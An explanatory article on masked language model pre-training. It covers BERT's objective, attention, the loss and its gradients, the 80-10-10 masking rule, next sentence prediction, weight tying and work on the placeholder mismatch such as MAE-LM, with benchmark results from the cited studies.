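# Masked language model pre-training: the objective, the mask rate and what encoders learn

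## What masked language modelling is and where it came from

Masked language modelling (MLM) is a method for training a neural network to represent text. A program hides some of the words in a passage, and the network learns to predict them from the visible words on both sides. The original text supplies the answers, so nobody has to label the data. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a paper from Google, gave the method its name and usual form, and its model became the template for a family of networks. Most of these networks turn text into vectors (lists of numbers) rather than write it. Other software uses the vectors to search, sort and score documents.

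### Tokens, embeddings and attention

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 entries, and a rarer word such as *flightless* is split into two of them, *flight* and *less*. The words in *The early bird catches the worm*, an example from Xiao and Zhu's textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2026), are common enough to be one token each, so the sentence is six tokens long.

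Every vocabulary entry has an embedding, a vector whose numbers the model learns during training. In the smaller version of BERT, each embedding has 768 numbers. The model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because the layers that follow don't otherwise take order into account. Without it, the model couldn't distinguish "a bird catching a worm" from "a worm catching a bird".

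That machinery is the Transformer, a stack of identical layers that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, designed for machine translation. Each layer computes a new vector for every position by attention. From the current vector at each position the layer derives three more: a query, a key and a value. To update *catches*, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the keys of all six positions, which gives six scores. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the sum of the six values under those weights. For all positions at once,

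$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing so large that learning stalls. The layer then adds the result to the vector that the position already had (a residual connection) and passes the sum through a small feed-forward network. After twelve such layers in the smaller BERT, or twenty-four in the larger, the vector at *catches* depends on the whole sentence.

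In an encoder, every position can attend to every other, so each token's representation can depend on the whole sentence. In a decoder, each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. Vaswani and colleagues enforced this by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. The original Transformer used an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder to write the translation. OpenAI's GPT kept only the decoder, and BERT, which came out a few months later, kept only the encoder.

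A decoder suits next-token prediction, in which the model predicts each token from those before it, and a model that can do this can also write. But when the goal is to represent text that already exists, a decoder ignores useful information in the later tokens. In *The early bird catches the worm*, it has to predict *early* from *The* alone, and thousands of words could follow *The*. The words after *early*, *bird catches the worm*, make it almost certain.

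### Why an encoder cannot predict every token

An encoder trained to predict the token at each position from unmasked input only has to learn to copy. The input embedding at the position of *bird*, for example, is the embedding of the answer, and the residual connections carry it to the top layer.

An engineer could try to hide each word from its own position by cutting the residual connection and forbidding the position to attend to itself. This works with one layer but fails with two. In the first layer, the position of *catches* takes in information about *bird*. In the second, the position of *bird* attends to *catches* and receives information about its own word. Devlin and colleagues wrote that two-sided conditioning would let each word indirectly "see itself" in a network of several layers. Training the encoder to predict the next token instead is no better, because the position of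 *bird* can simply attend to *catches*. A decoder avoids this problem because information in it flows only from left to right, so nothing about *catches* reaches the position of *bird*, however many layers there are.

Masking replaces *early* and *worm* with placeholder tokens before the first layer, so the model can attend freely in both directions without seeing the words it has to predict. However, the model gets a training signal only from the masked positions, and the text it learns from has words missing. Another drawback, which Xiao and Zhu point out, is that the model predicts the two words independently, although knowing *worm* would make *early* much easier to guess.

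ELMo, an earlier model from 2018, avoided the leak differently. It trained one network from left to right and a second from right to left, then joined their vectors end to end. Devlin and colleagues objected that this takes twice as much computation and that no layer combines context from both directions. It is also awkward for answering questions, since a right-to-left network processes the answer before the question.

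### From the cloze test to BERT

The exercise is much older than neural language models. In 1953 Wilson Taylor proposed the "cloze procedure", which measures a passage's readability by deleting words, asking people to restore them, and counting how often they succeed. Devlin and colleagues credit the test as their inspiration, but they use the missing words to train a model.

A similar idea developed separately in machine learning, through work on autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network that maps an input to an internal representation and then reconstructs the input from it. If the representation has enough room, the network can succeed by simply copying the input. In *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008) prevented this by setting a fixed share of the input values to zero and training the network to reconstruct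 the undamaged original. They also reasoned that a good representation should capture regularities that run across many parts of the input, so it should be recoverable from only some of those parts. They worked mainly with images of handwritten digits, but this reasoning applies fairly well to text. BERT differs from their method in that it predicts only the missing words instead of reconstructing the whole input.

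Before BERT, a 2016 system called context2vec predicted a word from the text on both sides of it, using an older kind of network that reads one word at a time. Devlin and colleagues cite context2vec. Their contribution was to apply the idea to a deep Transformer encoder and train it at what was then a large scale. They hid 15% of the tokens and went through 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia about forty times. The larger model, with 340 million parameters, took four days to train on 64 of Google's TPU chips. BERT also learned to judge whether one passage followed another in the source.

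BERT scored 80.5 on the GLUE benchmark (described below) against GPT's 72.8, but it had also trained on more text. A control run on BERT's own data removed that difference. Without the second task, the smaller model scored 77.8 on the SQuAD reading test when trained with left-to-right attention and next-token prediction, and 87.9 when trained with masking.

RoBERTa (2019) was essentially BERT with more text, longer training and no second task. After that, most of the field's effort went into decoders. Work on encoders revived with ModernBERT (2025), followed by NeoBERT (2025) and Ettin (2026). These models borrowed techniques from decoders, including better ways to encode position, layers that alternate between attending to nearby tokens and to the whole text, and training on trillions of tokens. Park, Lee and Kang (2026) observe in *UltraBERT* that these models kept the BERT-era masking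 recipe almost unchanged. Their own encoder, published in October 2026, attempts to update that recipe too.

### Pre-training, fine-tuning and what encoders do in 2026

Filling in blanks serves as pre-training for an encoder, a long and expensive first stage that needs only raw text. It is rarely the task people want the encoder for. The second stage, fine-tuning, trains the encoder further on labelled examples of a particular task, usually far fewer than the examples used in pre-training.

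Between pre-training and fine-tuning, the engineer replaces the output layer that predicted tokens with a new one. BERT places a special token at the start of every input, and for classification it uses that token's final vector to represent the whole text. The new layer needs one weight per label for each number in that vector, so three labels and a vector of 1,024 numbers require 3,072 new weights, on top of the 340 million that pre-training has already set. Fine-tuning then adjusts all of them together. Devlin and colleagues made three passes over the labelled data for each GLUE task, and training their SQuAD model took about half an hour on a single Cloud TPU.

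Another option is to freeze the encoder and train only a new network on top of its vectors. In finding the names of people, places and organisations in news text, the smaller BERT scored 96.1 when frozen and 96.4 when fine-tuned. Much of the necessary information was evidently in the vectors already, although the network on top was fairly capable.

Encoders survive in the age of large decoders mostly because they are cheap. Park and colleagues list the main uses:

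- Retrieval. The encoder turns every document in a collection into a vector ahead of time, then finds those nearest to the vector of a query. Chatbots that look things up before answering often depend on this step.
- Classification, where fine-tuned encoders have often matched much larger decoders on well-defined tasks.
- Data filtering, which means scoring web pages for quality before another model trains on them.
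- Reward modelling, which means scoring a model's answers so that reinforcement learning can favour the better ones.

### How to read the scores

**GLUE** is a set of nine English tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets. The model reads a sentence or a pair of sentences and judges, for example, whether a film review is positive, whether two questions mean the same, or whether one sentence follows from another. Most tasks are scored by the percentage of correct answers. CoLA, which tests whether the model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, is scored by a correlation on which uninformed guessing gets zero. The overall score is a plain average over tasks, so a task with 2,500 training examples counts as much as one with 393,000, and a one-point difference between two encoders may come from a single small dataset. Many papers leave out the ninth task,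 WNLI, because of flaws in its construction. The larger BERT's official score is 80.5, or 82.1 without WNLI.

**SQuAD** (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) tests reading with more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. Each answer is a stretch of the passage. The usual score, F1, measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the reference. If the reference is *early bird* and the model picks out *bird*, its answer is correct but covers only half of the reference, so it gets an F1 of 67. Under the stricter exact-match score it gets nothing. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018) introduced version 2.0, which adds questions that the passage does not answer. It reports that people reach an F1 of 89.5 on this version, while a program that always declines to answer already gets 48.9.

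**BEIR** tests retrieval. Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021), in *BEIR*, brought together 18 datasets, from tweets to biomedical papers, and evaluate systems on them without any training on those datasets. The measure is nDCG@10, which looks at the first ten documents returned for a query and gives more credit for relevant ones near the top:

$$\mathrm{nDCG@10}=\frac{1}{\mathrm{IDCG@10}}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)}.$$

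Here $r_i$ is the relevance of the document at rank $i$, and IDCG@10 is the value of the sum for the best possible ordering. When a query has one relevant document, the system scores 1 for ranking it first, 0.63 for second, 0.29 for tenth and 0 for anything lower. Papers usually multiply the average by 100. UltraBERT's 47.7 was the best BEIR result among the encoders that Park and colleagues compared, so a score below 50 isn't necessarily poor. A pre-trained encoder needs fine-tuning on search data before it can compete, so its score reflects both stages. Thakur and colleagues suspect that keyword search helped select the documents that annotators judged in many of the datasets, which would favour keyword methods over encoders.

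BLiMP tests grammar without any fine-tuning. It has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs that differ minimally, such as *Craig explored that grocery store* and *Craig explored that grocery stores*, an example from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). The model is right when it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. A masked model doesn't directly give a probability for a whole sentence, so researchers usually hide each token in turn and add up the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities. The sentences come from templates, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises them for their repetitive structure and often implausible meanings.

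**Perplexity** measures how well a model performs the pre-training task. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct tokens. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 4 means that the model does as well as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. When Devlin and colleagues enlarged BERT from 3 layers to 24 and widened it, perplexity on held-out text fell from 5.84 to 3.23, and accuracy on GLUE's largest task rose from 77.9% to 86.6%. Perplexity and task scores do not always improve together, although they did here. Park and colleagues found that the training loss can keep falling long after task scores level off. Perplexities from different mask rates are not comparable, because tokens are harder to predict when more of the sentence is masked.

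## One training step, from text to gradient

A training step hides some tokens in a batch of text, measures how well the encoder predicts them, and adjusts the encoder's weights to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. BERT's pre-training took a million such steps.

### The step in order

The program first splits the text into tokens and packs them into sequences. A sequence in BERT has up to 512 tokens, so it usually holds many sentences, and Devlin and colleagues put 256 sequences in each batch. The program then picks positions at random, 15% of them in BERT, and puts a placeholder token at most of them. (BERT treats a fifth of them differently, as the next section explains.)

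The encoder reads the altered sequence and produces one vector per position. Only the vectors at the selected positions go to a prediction head, which turns each one into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The loss is a single number, high when the correct tokens have low probabilities. Backpropagation computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would change the loss. An optimiser then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

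```
for each batch of token sequences x:
    M       = random 15% of the positions
    x_tilde = copy of x with the placeholder at positions M
    H       = encoder(x_tilde)        # one vector per position
    P       = softmax(head(H[M]))     # probabilities, only at M
    loss    = mean(-log P[correct tokens x[M]])
    grads   = backpropagate(loss)
    weights = optimiser(weights, grads)
```

BERT used the Adam optimiser, which adapts the size of the update for each weight separately. The overall learning rate rose to 0.0001 over the first 10,000 steps and then fell linearly. Later models used much larger batches. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) compared three batch sizes on the smaller BERT, using the same amount of computation for each. A million steps with 256 sequences each gave a perplexity of 3.99 on held-out text, 125,000 steps with about 2,000 sequences gave 3.68,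 and 31,000 steps with about 8,000 gave 3.77. They continued with the largest batch because it is easier to split across many machines. Park and colleagues used about four million tokens per step for UltraBERT, about 32 times as many as BERT.

### The loss

Let $x$ be the original sequence, $\tilde{x}$ the altered one and $\mathcal{M}$ the set of selected positions. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{i\in\mathcal{M}}\log p(x_i\mid\tilde{x}).$$

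Each term is the cross-entropy at one position, which here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct token. In practice the program divides the sum by the number of selected positions, so the loss doesn't depend on how many there are.

Suppose the program hides *early* and *worm* in *The early bird catches the worm*, and the model gives *early* a probability of 0.6 and *worm* a probability of 0.1. The losses are $-\log 0.6=0.51$ and $-\log 0.1=2.30$, and their mean is 1.41. The perplexity is $e^{1.41}$, or about 4.1. Most of the loss comes from *worm*, which the model predicted badly. Doubling the probability of a correct token lowers its loss by 0.69, so going from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the loss as much as going from 0.3 to 0.6.

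An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over 30,000 tokens has a loss of 10.3. The smaller BERT finished with a perplexity of 3.99, close to the one in the example. But perplexity depends heavily on the text and the set-up. In *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022) trained a model the size of the larger BERT with a shorter recipe and a different tokeniser. Its perplexity was 17.7 on another collection of text, also with 15% of the tokens masked.

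### How the gradient reaches the visible words

The gradient starts at the scores that the head produces before the softmax. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's score is the token's probability minus one for the correct token, and the token's probability for every other token. At the position of *worm*, the derivative is −0.9 for *worm* and the derivatives for all the other tokens sum to 0.9, so the update raises the score of *worm* and lowers the others. At the position of *early*, the corresponding values are only −0.4 and 0.4.

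In the simplest head, the score of a token $v$ is the dot product of the final vector $h_i$ with a vector $e_v$ that belongs to that token. The gradient with respect to $h_i$ is then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_i}{\partial h_i}=\sum_{v}p_v\,e_v-e_{x_i}.$$

The optimiser moves against the gradient, so $h_i$ moves towards the correct token's vector and away from the average of all token vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities.

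But $h_i$ is mostly a product of the other positions. The placeholder at *worm* is the same token as the placeholder at *early*, and apart from its position it carries no information about the missing word. Everything else comes through attention. In one attention layer, the output at the masked position is $o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$, where $v_j$ is now the value at position $j$ and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight. Write $g$ for the gradient that arrives at $o_i$ from above, and $s_{ij}$ for the score from which the softmax computes $a_{ij}$. Then

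$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_j}=a_{ij}\,g,\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_{ij}}=a_{ij}\,g\cdot(v_j-o_i).$$

The first equation gives each visible position a share of the gradient in proportion to its attention weight from the masked position. If the position of *worm* gives *bird* a weight of 0.4 and the second *the* a weight of 0.05, the value at *bird* gets eight times as much gradient as the value at *the*. The second equation determines how the attention scores change. If giving more weight to the value at *bird* would lower the loss, the update raises the score between *worm* and *bird* by changing both the query at *worm* and the key at *bird*.

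The layer computed the key and the value at *bird* from the vector that the layer below produced there. The gradient therefore continues into that vector, and from there to every position that *bird* attended to. It finally reaches the embeddings of *bird*, *catches* and the other visible words. The model didn't have to predict these words in this step, but the update still makes their representations more useful for predicting their neighbours.

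The exception is the top layer's vector at a visible position, which doesn't affect the loss because no prediction head uses it and no later layer attends to it. It improves only indirectly, because the top layer applies the same weights at every position. This may partly explain why the last layer isn't always the best one to use. In Devlin and colleagues' name-finding test with BERT frozen, the second-to-last layer on its own scored 95.6, compared with 94.9 for the last layer.

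### The prediction head and its shared weights

The main part of the head is a matrix whose rows are the vectors $e_v$ from the previous equations, one per vocabulary entry. In BERT's released code, the final vector first passes through one more small layer, and the head adds a learned constant to each token's score. Neither addition matters much. *Cramming* (2022), a study of what one GPU can train in a day, reports a masked loss of 1.89 and 81.0% accuracy on MNLI, GLUE's largest task, without the extra layer, compared with 1.88 and 80.5% with it.

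The matrix has the same shape as the table of input embeddings, and BERT uses one matrix for both. Before BERT, Press and Wolf (2016) tested this sharing in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, on recurrent networks that predict the next word. One of their models shrank from 66 to 51 million parameters, and its perplexity on new text improved from 78.4 to 74.3. They also showed that an input table receives gradients only in the rows for words in the text, while an output matrix receives them in every row at every prediction, because the update pushes every token's probability up or down. In the running example, *worm* doesn't occur in the altered input, so its input embedding receives a gradient in this step only because it is shared with the head.

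For an encoder, saving parameters by sharing one matrix between the input and output is less useful than it looks. In *Rethinking embedding coupling in pre-trained language models*, Chung, Févry and colleagues (2020) point out that engineers usually discard the output matrix after pre-training, so a separate one would add nothing to the model people use. The shared matrix accounts for 23 million of the smaller BERT's 110 million parameters, and for 92 million of the 178 million in the multilingual version, with its larger vocabulary. Giving the multilingual model two separate matrices of the same size raised its average on a set of multilingual tasks only from 62.3 to 62.7.

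Making the output vectors longer had a larger effect. Chung and colleagues kept the input embeddings at 128 numbers and varied the output vectors:

| Length of output vectors | Parameters in pre-training | Parameters in fine-tuning | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 115 million | 100 million | 56.6 |
| 768 | 192 million | 100 million | 60.2 |
| 3,072 | 469 million | 100 million | 61.8 |

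All three models are the same size once the output matrix is removed, so the benefit must have passed into the remaining layers. Chung and colleagues argue that a small head forces the last layers to specialise more in picking a token, which makes them less useful for anything else. Extra capacity elsewhere didn't have the same effect. A model with eleven additional layers, which they removed after pre-training, scored 58.0, compared with 60.2 for the model with 768-number output vectors and about as many parameters.

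Research on decoders suggests why sharing one matrix between input and output might do harm. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a decoder with about a billion parameters, one with a shared matrix and one with separate matrices. After they fitted a linear map between the matrices, the shared one had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the separate output matrix and 0.53 with the separate input matrix. Gradients from the output side are much larger early in training, so the shared matrix mostly becomes an output matrix, and the first layers receive embeddings better suited to output than to input. The two versions had also trained on different editions of their dataset, but the bias shrank when Lopardo and colleagues scaled up the input gradients during training, which supports their explanation.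 The balance between input and output gradients could be different in a masked encoder, which predicts far fewer tokens than it takes as input.

However, separate matrices are not always better. *Leviathan* (2026) reports that a language model with separate matrices did worse than one with a shared matrix throughout a run of 8.4 billion tokens, despite having about 50% more parameters. That is a short run by current standards, and many large decoders now use separate matrices, as does UltraBERT. Park and colleagues found that encoders trained at mask rates of 6% and 50% had almost identical input embeddings but clearly different output matrices, which also suggests that the two matrices serve different functions.

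### The loss as alignment

In *Contextual Representation Learning beyond Masked Language Modeling*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) use the dot product in the head to interpret the whole objective. The final vector at a masked position blends information from the surrounding words. To lower the loss, the model has to align this blend with the fixed embedding of the missing word, which Fu and colleagues call an anchor. The softmax also spreads the embeddings apart, because the blend must align better with the missing word than with other tokens.

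They draw two criticisms from this. One is that the encoder can only learn as much about context as the anchors allow, and the anchors start out random. They tested this by training a small BERT with frozen embeddings. When the embeddings were random, the model's vectors for two tokens from the same passage were hardly more alike than those for tokens from different passages. When the embeddings came from a fully trained model, vectors from the same passage were clearly more alike by about step 4,000.

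Fu and colleagues' other criticism is that a passage with several blanks has several anchors. The vector for *catches* has to help predict both *early* and *worm*, whose embeddings point in different directions. They argue that this pulls the vectors of one passage into separate clusters, at the expense of representing what the passage as a whole is about. In an ordinary run, tokens from the same passage at first became more similar to each other, relative to tokens from different passages, but became less similar again later in training.

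The proposed remedy, TACO, adds a second loss. It subtracts each token's embedding from its final vector and treats the remainder as the contribution of the context. It then trains the remainders of nearby tokens to be similar to each other and different from those of tokens in other passages. For the small BERT, the average GLUE score on development data rose from 75.0 to 76.2, and TACO came within 0.1 points of the ordinary model's score in a fifth of the steps. For a model the size of BERT-base, the average rose from 80.9 to 81.8.

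The speed-up is the stronger result. About half of the small model's gain comes from one task, CoLA, and the gain on the official test data is 0.5 points. The falling similarity is also weaker evidence than it seems. An encoder has to give *bird* and *catches* different vectors for a later network to label one as a noun and the other as a verb, so some separation within a passage is desirable.

### Fixed and redrawn masks

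For BERT, Devlin and colleagues chose the masks before training began and saved the altered text. They made ten copies of the data with different masks, so over forty passes through the text, the model trained on each version of a passage four times. The alternative is to draw a new mask each time a passage comes up.

Liu and colleagues compared fixed masks with redrawn ones on the smaller BERT, with five runs each. Redrawing raised F1 on SQuAD 2.0 from 78.3 to 78.7 and accuracy on film reviews from 92.5% to 92.9%, but lowered accuracy on MNLI from 84.3% to 84.0%. These differences are too small to show clearly which method is better. They adopted redrawing partly because it is more efficient, and expected it to matter more in longer training.

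Whether masks are fixed or redrawn matters less for newer encoders. UltraBERT trained on two trillion tokens from a collection of about 1.2 trillion, so it saw each passage less than twice on average. Even with fixed masks, it would seldom have seen the same mask on a passage again.

### BERT's second task

Besides filling in blanks, BERT was also trained on next sentence prediction. Each input had two passages with a separator token between them, and every token had an added vector marking its passage. Half the time the second passage followed the first in the source, and otherwise it came from a random place in the collection. In the examples Devlin and colleagues give, *the man went to the store* precedes either *he bought a gallon of milk* or *penguins are flightless birds*. A small classifier used the final vector of the special token at the start of the input to predict whether the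 second passage followed the first. The total loss was the mean loss on the blanks plus the classifier's mean loss.

Devlin and colleagues added next-sentence prediction because they wanted the model to learn how sentences relate, which predicting masked words does not directly train it to do. When they left the task out, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 84.9% on QNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence contains the answer to a question. Scores on MNLI and SQuAD each fell by about half a point.

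Liu and colleagues got the opposite result. They trained the smaller BERT with four kinds of input, two with the second task and two without. RACE, in the last column, is a set of multiple-choice reading questions from English exams in China.

| Input | Second task | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two passages | Yes | 78.7 | 84.0 | 64.2 |
| Two single sentences | Yes | 76.2 | 82.9 | 63.0 |
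| Continuous text, across documents | No | 79.1 | 84.7 | 64.8 |
| Continuous text, one document | No | 79.7 | 84.7 | 65.6 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that Devlin and colleagues may have removed the second loss but kept the paired passages. Then half of the inputs would still have joined two unrelated texts, neither of which helps with the blanks in the other, and the model would have gained nothing from the pairing. Liu and colleagues did not test that combination themselves. Their comparison changes the input and the loss together, so we can't tell from it which one hurt performance.

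Next sentence prediction was probably also too easy. BERT reached 97% to 98% accuracy on it, and a random passage is usually on a different topic, so the model could do well without following the connection between sentences. *On Losses for Modern Language Models* (2020) also concludes that the task is a poor fit for BERT, and reports that other auxiliary tasks, such as ones based on the importance of words, helped substantially. Most later encoders, including RoBERTa and UltraBERT, train without next sentence prediction.

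### What a step costs

The encoder has to process every position, because the model uses the visible words to predict the hidden ones, but the head only has to process the selected positions. In the smaller BERT, each position passes through about 85 million weights in the twelve layers, and the head's matrix has another 23 million. Scoring every position would therefore add roughly a quarter to the computation, while scoring 15% of them adds about 4%. Scoring only the selected positions also saves memory, because a full batch then needs about 590 million scores instead of almost four billion.

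A 512-token sequence gives a masked model only about 77 predictions, while a decoder of the same size gets more than 500 from almost the same amount of computation. Wettig and colleagues consider this a significant computational disadvantage. Fu and colleagues also trained the model to predict the visible tokens, which it can simply copy, and saw no significant improvement. Replaced token detection, covered in a later section, changes the task so that every position provides a training signal.

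Even so, a masked model doesn't need six or seven times as many training steps as a left-to-right one. Devlin and colleagues trained the smaller BERT both ways and tracked its accuracy on MNLI. The masked model converged only slightly more slowly and was more accurate almost from the start.

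## What stands in the place of a hidden token

During pre-training, an encoder reads text in which placeholders replace some of the tokens. The text it reads later, when classifying reviews or searching documents, has no placeholders. Devlin and colleagues saw this mismatch as a drawback and devised a rule to reduce it, which was also used to train RoBERTa and many later encoders. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the rule helps and how much harm the placeholder does.

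### BERT's 80-10-10 rule

BERT's program selects 15% of the positions. At each one, it puts the placeholder 80% of the time and a random token from the vocabulary 10% of the time, and it leaves the original token alone the remaining 10% of the time. The model has to predict the original token in all three cases. In a sequence of 512 tokens, about 77 positions are selected, of which about 61 get the placeholder, 8 get a random token and 8 keep the original.

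If the program selects *worm*, the model usually receives *The early bird catches the [MASK]*. Occasionally it receives *The early bird catches the apple*, or the original sentence, and then nothing marks the position as selected. Devlin and colleagues argued that the encoder therefore has to keep a contextual representation of every token, because the input doesn't show which tokens it will have to predict or which are wrong. If every selected token were masked, training wouldn't require the top layer's vector at a visible position to represent the word there. Leaving some selected tokens unchanged adds that requirement, and replacing others with random tokens keeps the model from copying every visible word without using the context.

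However, an unchanged token adds almost nothing to the loss. Suppose the context alone gives *worm* a probability of 0.1, as in the earlier example, and the program selects the position but leaves *worm* in place. The word could be the original or a random replacement, and the program uses the two treatments equally often. The original text has *worm* there one time in ten, while a random draw from 30,000 tokens produces it one time in 30,000. The odds are therefore 3,000 to 1 that the word is the original, so a well-trained model can give it a probability of 0.9997. The loss is then 0.0003, compared with 2.30 when a placeholder hides the word. The gradient is just as small, unless the vector drifts so far from its own word that the head can no longer identify it.

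Random tokens raise the loss. If the program replaces *worm* with *apple*, which is very unlikely in this context, the model can detect the error and predict *worm* about as well as it would from a placeholder. If the random token is *fish*, and *fish* has a probability of 0.02 here, the odds are 600 to 1 that it is the original, and the loss on *worm* rises to about 8.7. Random draws are rarely that plausible. They more regularly raise the loss at other positions. A model predicting *early* now has *apple* in its context instead of *worm*, and no symbol marks it as false.

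### Testing the rule

Devlin and colleagues compared six mixtures on MNLI and on finding names in news text. For the second task they tried the encoder both fine-tuned and frozen, expecting the mismatch to matter more for a frozen encoder, which has no chance to adjust to text without placeholders. (The name-finding scores are lower than the ones quoted earlier for BERT, but only the differences matter here.)

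| Placeholder | Unchanged | Random | Names, frozen | Names, fine-tuned | MNLI, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 94.9 | 95.4 | 84.2 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 94.0 | 94.9 | 84.3 |
| 80% | 20% | 0% | 94.7 | 95.2 | 84.4 |
| 80% | 0% | 20% | 94.6 | 95.2 | 84.1 |
| 0% | 20% | 80% | 94.6 | 94.8 | 83.7 |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 94.6 | 94.9 | 83.6 |

On MNLI, plain placeholders did as well as BERT's mixture. With the encoder frozen, they did worst, 0.9 points behind BERT's mixture, while the five mixtures that include some real tokens were within 0.3 points of each other. A frozen encoder seems to benefit from making some predictions at positions that hold real tokens, in almost any proportion. Using only random tokens removes the placeholder, and so the mismatch, but it lowered the MNLI score to 83.6, probably because wrong words damage the context more than blanks do.

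Wettig and colleagues repeated the test in 2022 with a larger model and 40% of the tokens selected. Plain placeholders did as well as the 80-10-10 rule or better on most tasks. At that rate the rule replaces 4% of the input with random tokens, compared with 1.5% in BERT, so it does more damage to the context. Their result agrees with Devlin and colleagues' MNLI results, but because they fine-tuned their models, it doesn't test the rule's advantage for frozen encoders.

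### Dimensions that serve only the placeholder

The mismatch could be harmful even if the rule has only a small effect, because the rule leaves most of the placeholders in place. Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling*, argue that some of the model's dimensions come to represent only the placeholder. When the input has no placeholders, these dimensions go unused unless fine-tuning trains them from scratch.

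Their argument is about rank. Take the vectors that one layer produces for many tokens and stack them into a matrix, with a row for each token and 768 columns. The rank of the matrix is the number of independent directions that the rows span. Small perturbations give almost any large matrix full rank, so for measurements Meng and colleagues use an effective rank, the smallest number of directions that accounts for 90% of the variance:

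$$\mathrm{rank}_{0.9}(H)=\min\left\{k:\ \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^2}\ \ge\ 0.9\right\}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of columns and $\sigma_i$ is the $i$th largest singular value of $H$, which measures how far the vectors spread along the $i$th direction.

The first step is a lemma that the rank of the placeholder vectors must rise from the bottom of the encoder to the top. At the input, each is the same embedding plus a position vector, so together they span few directions. At the top, the head has to turn them into probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Hidden words and their contexts vary so much that these probability distributions differ in many independent ways. The simplest head only multiplies each vector by a fixed matrix, so the vectors must already contain that variety. The loss does not directly require the same of the vectors of visible tokens.

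Next comes a proof by contradiction that, at some layer, the placeholder vectors must reach outside the space that the real tokens' vectors span. Suppose they never did. Attention replaces each vector with a weighted average, and repeated averaging makes vectors more alike. If $R^{l}$ is the difference between the real tokens' vectors at layer $l$ and a matrix whose rows are all the same, then

$$\lVert R^{l}\rVert\le 4\epsilon\,\lVert R^{l-1}\rVert^{3},$$

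where $\epsilon$ depends mainly on the layer's weights. Once $R$ is small, it shrinks extremely fast, and the real tokens' vectors become nearly identical. The placeholder vectors are combinations of them by assumption, so they become nearly identical too, which contradicts the lemma.

The proof covers attention alone. A real Transformer also has residual connections and feed-forward networks, which counteract this kind of collapse. The bound also guarantees shrinkage only if $R$ is small enough initially. The theorem therefore makes the effect plausible for a model like BERT but does not establish it, so the measurements are stronger evidence.

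Meng and colleagues ran a 12-layer RoBERTa model over five million tokens of held-out text, first with 15% of the tokens masked and then with the text intact. The effective rank was generally lower for the intact text, and the gap was widest in the deeper layers. The rank of the placeholder vectors rose through the layers, as the lemma predicts. A model trained with the 80-10-10 rule also showed a clear gap, as expected, since four fifths of the selected positions still hold the placeholder.

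### Keeping the placeholder out of the encoder

A lower effective rank doesn't necessarily make an encoder worse at its tasks. To find out whether it does, Meng and colleagues built MAE-LM, which drops the hidden tokens from the encoder's input altogether. The encoder reads only the visible tokens, each with its original position. Its output goes to a second, smaller network of four layers, along with placeholders at the hidden positions, and the second network makes the predictions. After pre-training, the engineer discards it and keeps the encoder. (Papers call the second network a decoder, although every position in it can attend to every other.)

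Meng and colleagues compared MAE-LM with a RoBERTa model they trained on the same 16 gigabytes of text. MAE-LM averaged 86.1 on eight GLUE tasks, compared with 85.2 for RoBERTa, and its F1 on SQuAD 2.0 was 84.1, compared with 81.5. It needed only about 40% of its training time to match RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI. The SQuAD gain is more convincing than the GLUE gain, because half of the GLUE gain comes from RTE, the smallest of the eight tasks, and MAE-LM scored 1.2 points lower on CoLA. A 24-layer MAE-LM beat published RoBERTa scores by only 0.4 points on each benchmark, though it had trained on half as much data.

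Several variants help to locate the cause.

| What the encoder reads | Extra network | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| Text with placeholders | None | 85.2 |
| Text with placeholders | Continues from the encoder's placeholder vectors | 85.1 |
| Text with placeholders | Starts again from fresh placeholders | 85.9 |
| Text with random tokens instead of placeholders | Yes | 85.1 |
| Visible tokens only (MAE-LM) | Adds the placeholders | 86.1 |

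Adding the extra network alone makes no difference. Starting that network from fresh placeholders gives most of the benefit, even though the encoder still reads placeholders in that variant. The harm therefore seems to come mainly from using the encoder's placeholder vectors to make the prediction, which also raises their rank in the lemma. Filling the gaps with random tokens avoids the placeholder symbol but corrupts the context, much as it did for BERT. Replaced token detection, a separate method, instead fills them with plausible tokens from a small generator model.

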